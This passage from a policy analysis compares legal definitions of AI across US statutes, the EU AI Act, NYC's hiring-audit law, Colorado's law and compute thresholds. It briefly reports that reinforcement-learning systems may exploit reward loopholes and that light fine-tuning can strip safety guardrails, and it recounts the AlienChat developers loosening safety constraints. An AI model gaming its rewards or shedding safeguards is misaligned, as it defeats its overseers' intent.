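Applying the definitions to particular software makes their differences easier to see. The macro in the table below copies figures from invoices into a monthly report. The regression score estimates whether a borrower will default, using coefficients fitted to past loans. The expert system combines rules written by doctors to suggest a diagnosis, and the chatbot runs on a large language model.

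| Case | Section 238(g) | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet macro | probably not, though the fourth limb leaves room for argument | no | no |
| Logistic regression score | yes, as machine learning | probably | disputed |
| Hand-written expert system | probably, under the second or fifth limb | doubtful, because no automated analysis built its model | probably |
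| Chatbot | yes | probably | yes |

The macro doesn't make predictions or adapt, so it could count as AI only under the vague phrase "approximate a cognitive task", since adding up invoices is a cognitive task when a clerk does it. M-25-21 settles the question for federal agencies by excluding systems that follow only human-defined rules.

The expert system is the hardest case for American law. Section 238(g) seems to cover a medical expert system, since diagnosis surely requires something like human cognition and the program reasons from facts to a conclusion. Yet M-25-21, which applies the same definition, would exclude the program if the doctors' rules alone determined its behaviour. An agency lawyer could reply that the rules combine in ways no doctor foresaw, much as the European Commission argues. OMB's wording leaves little room for this argument, because the program would still be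 following only rules that people wrote.

Section 9401(3) probably covers chatbots, because a language model works by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and its developers set the goals of its training. But the statute keeps the 2019 wording that the OECD has since revised, so a developer could still argue that no human defined the chatbot's objectives.

In 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that the EU and the US were converging on a legal definition of AI. He had good grounds at the time, because Biden's order had just adopted the statutory text derived from the OECD's definition, and EU negotiators were moving towards the OECD's wording as well. The table supports his claim for the vocabulary and for the easy cases, the macro and the chatbot. It supports the claim much less for the regression score and the expert system, where a shared definition would be most useful.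 The US also still uses two definitions that can classify the same expert system differently.

### When the definition blocks state law

The breadth of these definitions has done little harm so far because most of them direct the government's own staff. If an agency wrongly lists a macro as AI, its staff fill in an unnecessary entry, and OMB can correct the practice with a new memo. Orders 13859 and 13960 state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. Even the "AI washing" Dalton fears mainly wastes public money.

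When a federal law pre-empts, or blocks, state rules on AI, the public loses any state protections against products that the definition covers by mistake, and Congress might not replace those protections. Dalton makes a related point, warning that regulation needs more precision and so should not reuse a definition written for budgets and organisation.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The bill took its basic definition of AI from 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) and counted any tool that used AI even in part as an AI system. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process that was derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced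 or replaced a human decision.

That last definition made the doubts about 9401(3) almost irrelevant for scoring software. A regression score comes from statistical modelling, so the moratorium would have covered it whether or not it was AI. "Data analytics" might even cover a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by the average performance of past employees from the same college. If a state had required firms to test such rankings for bias, a firm would have saved money by arguing that the moratorium covered its simple model, whereas in Europe it would save money by arguing that the model was not AI.

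The bill exempted generally applicable laws, such as an ordinary ban on discrimination in hiring, if they treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. The exemption would have protected a state law written specifically for automated scoring less, because the bill's definition already covered most of the software AI could be compared with. The Senate made the moratorium a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it.

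In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. The order defines neither AI nor a state AI law, so officials have to decide for themselves which laws to pursue. This gap is less serious than it would be in a statute, because an order cannot repeal a state law and the task force still has to persuade a judge. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Jung argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

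The White House asked for such a law in a March 2026 roadmap, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described as unlikely to pass that year. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

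This ban is much narrower than the one the Senate rejected. A state could presumably still regulate how an employer uses a hiring score, since using a model is different from developing it. That distinction would be hard to apply to a law requiring vendors to test a model for bias before selling it, because the vendor would say the law regulates development and the state would say it regulates sales to employers. There could also be a dispute over whether courts should judge "targeting" by a law's purpose or its effects. The ban might cover regression models too, unless the bill limited "AI model" to larger models.

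Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

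By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no such standard. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard could still follow. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could change its definitions.

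## Laws that define something narrower than AI

A legislature that cannot define AI well can regulate something easier to identify. New York City regulates one use of AI, automated hiring. California regulates models trained with very large amounts of computation, and the EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Schuett argued for narrower targets before any of these laws took effect.

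### Schuett's argument

Schuett argues that regulation should reduce particular risks, so laws should name the sources of those risks instead of "AI". The sources are how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do, and he thinks legislators can define these better than they can define AI. In his view, a law should apply to "AI" only if the term has a good legal definition, and existing definitions fail the most important of his six tests. He doubts that a better one is possible, because the term will always cover systems with very different risks.

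Schuett answers the objection that courts routinely handle vague terms by arguing that some terms are vaguer than others and that "AI" is extremely vague. Judges would face the same problem if the definition were left to them.

He gives examples of each source of risk. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and may exploit a loophole in how its designers set them. Facial recognition can be biased by gender or race. A system with sensors and motors can injure someone directly, unlike a program that only displays text.

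Schuett rates none of these categories as sufficient alone. A law on reinforcement learning would cover harmless game-playing programs, and a law on machines that move objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. He therefore prefers to combine them, as in a law on facial recognition systems that law enforcement uses and that were trained by supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples. Each added condition makes the law less over-inclusive but also gives people another way to avoid it. A police force could avoid his sample law, for example, by buying a face-matching system trained without labels.

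Techniques are also harder to tell apart than Schuett suggests. He says that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning, and that the EU should consider distinguishing them. But a regression fitted to records of past hires learns from labelled examples, so it meets his own definition of supervised learning. Distinguishing the two would therefore revive the EU's dispute about credit scorecards.

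Schuett thought the European Commission's 2021 proposal was close to his approach. He called its definition of AI an "empty shell" because the lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so its definition matters much more.

Lists of uses also go out of date. Schuett concedes that new applications will almost certainly emerge, and that listing them is less useful for a future system with general intelligence. Systems with many uses already cause this problem. The same chatbot can write a poem and rank job applications, and its developer may not know about either use. EU negotiators added the rules for general-purpose AI models partly for this reason. The Commission can add new uses to parts of the Act's high-risk list, but it may not notice them until they have harmed someone.

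### New York City's hiring law

Most proposed AI laws in the US are tailored to specific uses and industries, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, was the first US law on automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

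The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score, and the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace" its discretion in hiring or promotion. The code excludes calculators and spreadsheets only if they neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, so a spreadsheet that ranks candidates could still count.

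The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, clarified both parts of the definition in its *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). For the technique to qualify, a computer must at least partly choose the inputs and how much each one counts, to make the predictions or classifications more accurate. A regression fitted to past hires qualifies, but software in which a manager sets how many points a degree earns does not. The rules address regression more clearly than the European Commission has.

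Employers can avoid the law because of how the agency reads "substantially assist or replace." An employer is covered only if it relies on the score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and interviews and references 30% each, is therefore covered, while one that uses the same tool but gives interviews 40% and the score 30% is not, even though the score may still decide who gets the job. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the law initially covered most such tools but that its scope changed late in drafting.

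Outsiders can rarely check these weights. *Null Compliance* (2024) tested what outsiders could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They found that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

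Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

An employer without a published audit might have no tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be hiding the results, so the low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law because they cannot tell whether it applies, a situation the study calls "null compliance." *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) likewise describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

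The sample consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. These limits could have affected the percentages, but a better sample would still not show how employers weigh scores.

The published audit results looked suspiciously good. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of Hispanic women and 50% of the most selected group, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market were. Some auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

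This may be a rational choice. By the study's calculation, breaking the city's law costs at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. In addition, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right agency.

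The law's poor results are therefore partly the agency's fault, since more careful staff would have found more problems under the same definition. But staff could not have learned from checking websites whether an employer gave a score 30% or 40% of the weight. They might learn this by interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools, which the agency has agreed to do where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff and advises companies to list their hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

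### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which defined AI systems much as the OECD does, covered those that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other matters. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of changing the result, so the employer that gave a score 30% of the weight would probably have been covered.

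The legislature postponed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" one of these decisions. It regulates computation on personal data that produces outputs such as scores and recommendations, so a company gains little by arguing that its regression model is not AI. Even the software with hand-set points may be covered. Employers can still argue about what "materially" means, but on an ordinary reading a score can be material without outweighing everything else.

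### Counting computation

Some laws classify a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, regardless of how people use it. This quantity, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly additions and multiplications.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Additional test | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | none | reports to the federal government |
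| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI models | 10^23 | can generate text, speech, images or video | normally counts as general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | must be a general-purpose AI model | added duties to assess and reduce risks, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | over $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties | published safety framework |
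| New York State's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | over $500 million in annual revenue | published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

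6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model's training compute is 63 times the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so it would normally count as a general-purpose AI model if it generates text. It is only 63% of the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and about 6% of the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York. Order 14110 would not have covered the model either, unless its data were mainly biological. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would trigger the EU's stricter duties but not the American laws.

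The formula covers only the main training run. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model, so a developer near the limit has to include it.

The revenue tests spare universities and small companies the cost of the fullest duties. But revenue shows which developers can afford to comply, not which models are dangerous. A start-up with plenty of investment and few customers could train a model as capable as a large company's and still have lighter duties. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue as part of a company's own, so a large group cannot avoid the test by setting up a small subsidiary.

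Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it is getting worse. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 a little over two years later, and the American laws would no longer cover it. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also transfers ability with little training compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this by covering some models distilled from larger ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not count as training.

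Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, but accepted that compute is a crude measure and proposed using it only as a first filter. Its great advantage is that the developer knows roughly how much computation it has planned and paid for before the model exists, while a regulator can test the model's abilities only afterwards. A number is also harder to argue about than terms such as "infers" or "substantially assist".

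This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers a closer look, as in the EU. There, a provider can argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. It is a weaker defence of the American state laws, which exclude a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, however capable it is. California requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature would have to enact them.

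### Where a model ends

A threshold for models works only if people know what counts as part of the model. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model. Sun and colleagues reviewed existing definitions in March 2026 and found that this gap was common. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that had a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" close to "AI model" or "AI system". Of the 896 papers they found, 37 met their criteria. They also manually reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents.

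One review found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with some counted twice. Many of the model definitions described a model only as part of a system, or covered only one kind of model. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, but by 2024 it described a model as a core component that makes inferences. The newer description suits large language models better, since it is hard to say what a chatbot's model represents.

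Sun and colleagues propose defining a neural network model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, is therefore part of the system but not the model, as is a database that the chatbot searches for answers. A small set of trained parameters added to adapt a model is part of that model.

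It is less clear whether safety filters are part of the model. Sun and colleagues say in one place that a filter may be if it has trained parameters, but elsewhere they treat output filters as part of the system. Their definition leaves out hand-built models, such as those in expert systems, because they wrote it for the neural networks they think most need regulating.

The definition helps to identify when a model has changed, but it doesn't specify how large a change makes a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that would mean training on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens would use less than a tenth of one percent of the original compute. Yet Sun and colleagues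 cite evidence that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails, so a change that uses little compute can matter more than one that uses a lot.

Their clearest case on responsibility involves AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app built on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the app's two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app merely gave people access to it. The court looked at how they had changed the system prompt, set the safety constraints and designed the conversations. It held them responsible, and they appealed.

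Sun and colleagues would reach the same result, because the developers changed only parts of the system outside the model. If the developers had instead fine-tuned the model to write the same material, they would have changed the model itself, and it would be strange to blame the original company for that. Distinguishing the model from the rest of the system helps a court work out which component produced the harm, but the court still has to ask who changed that component.
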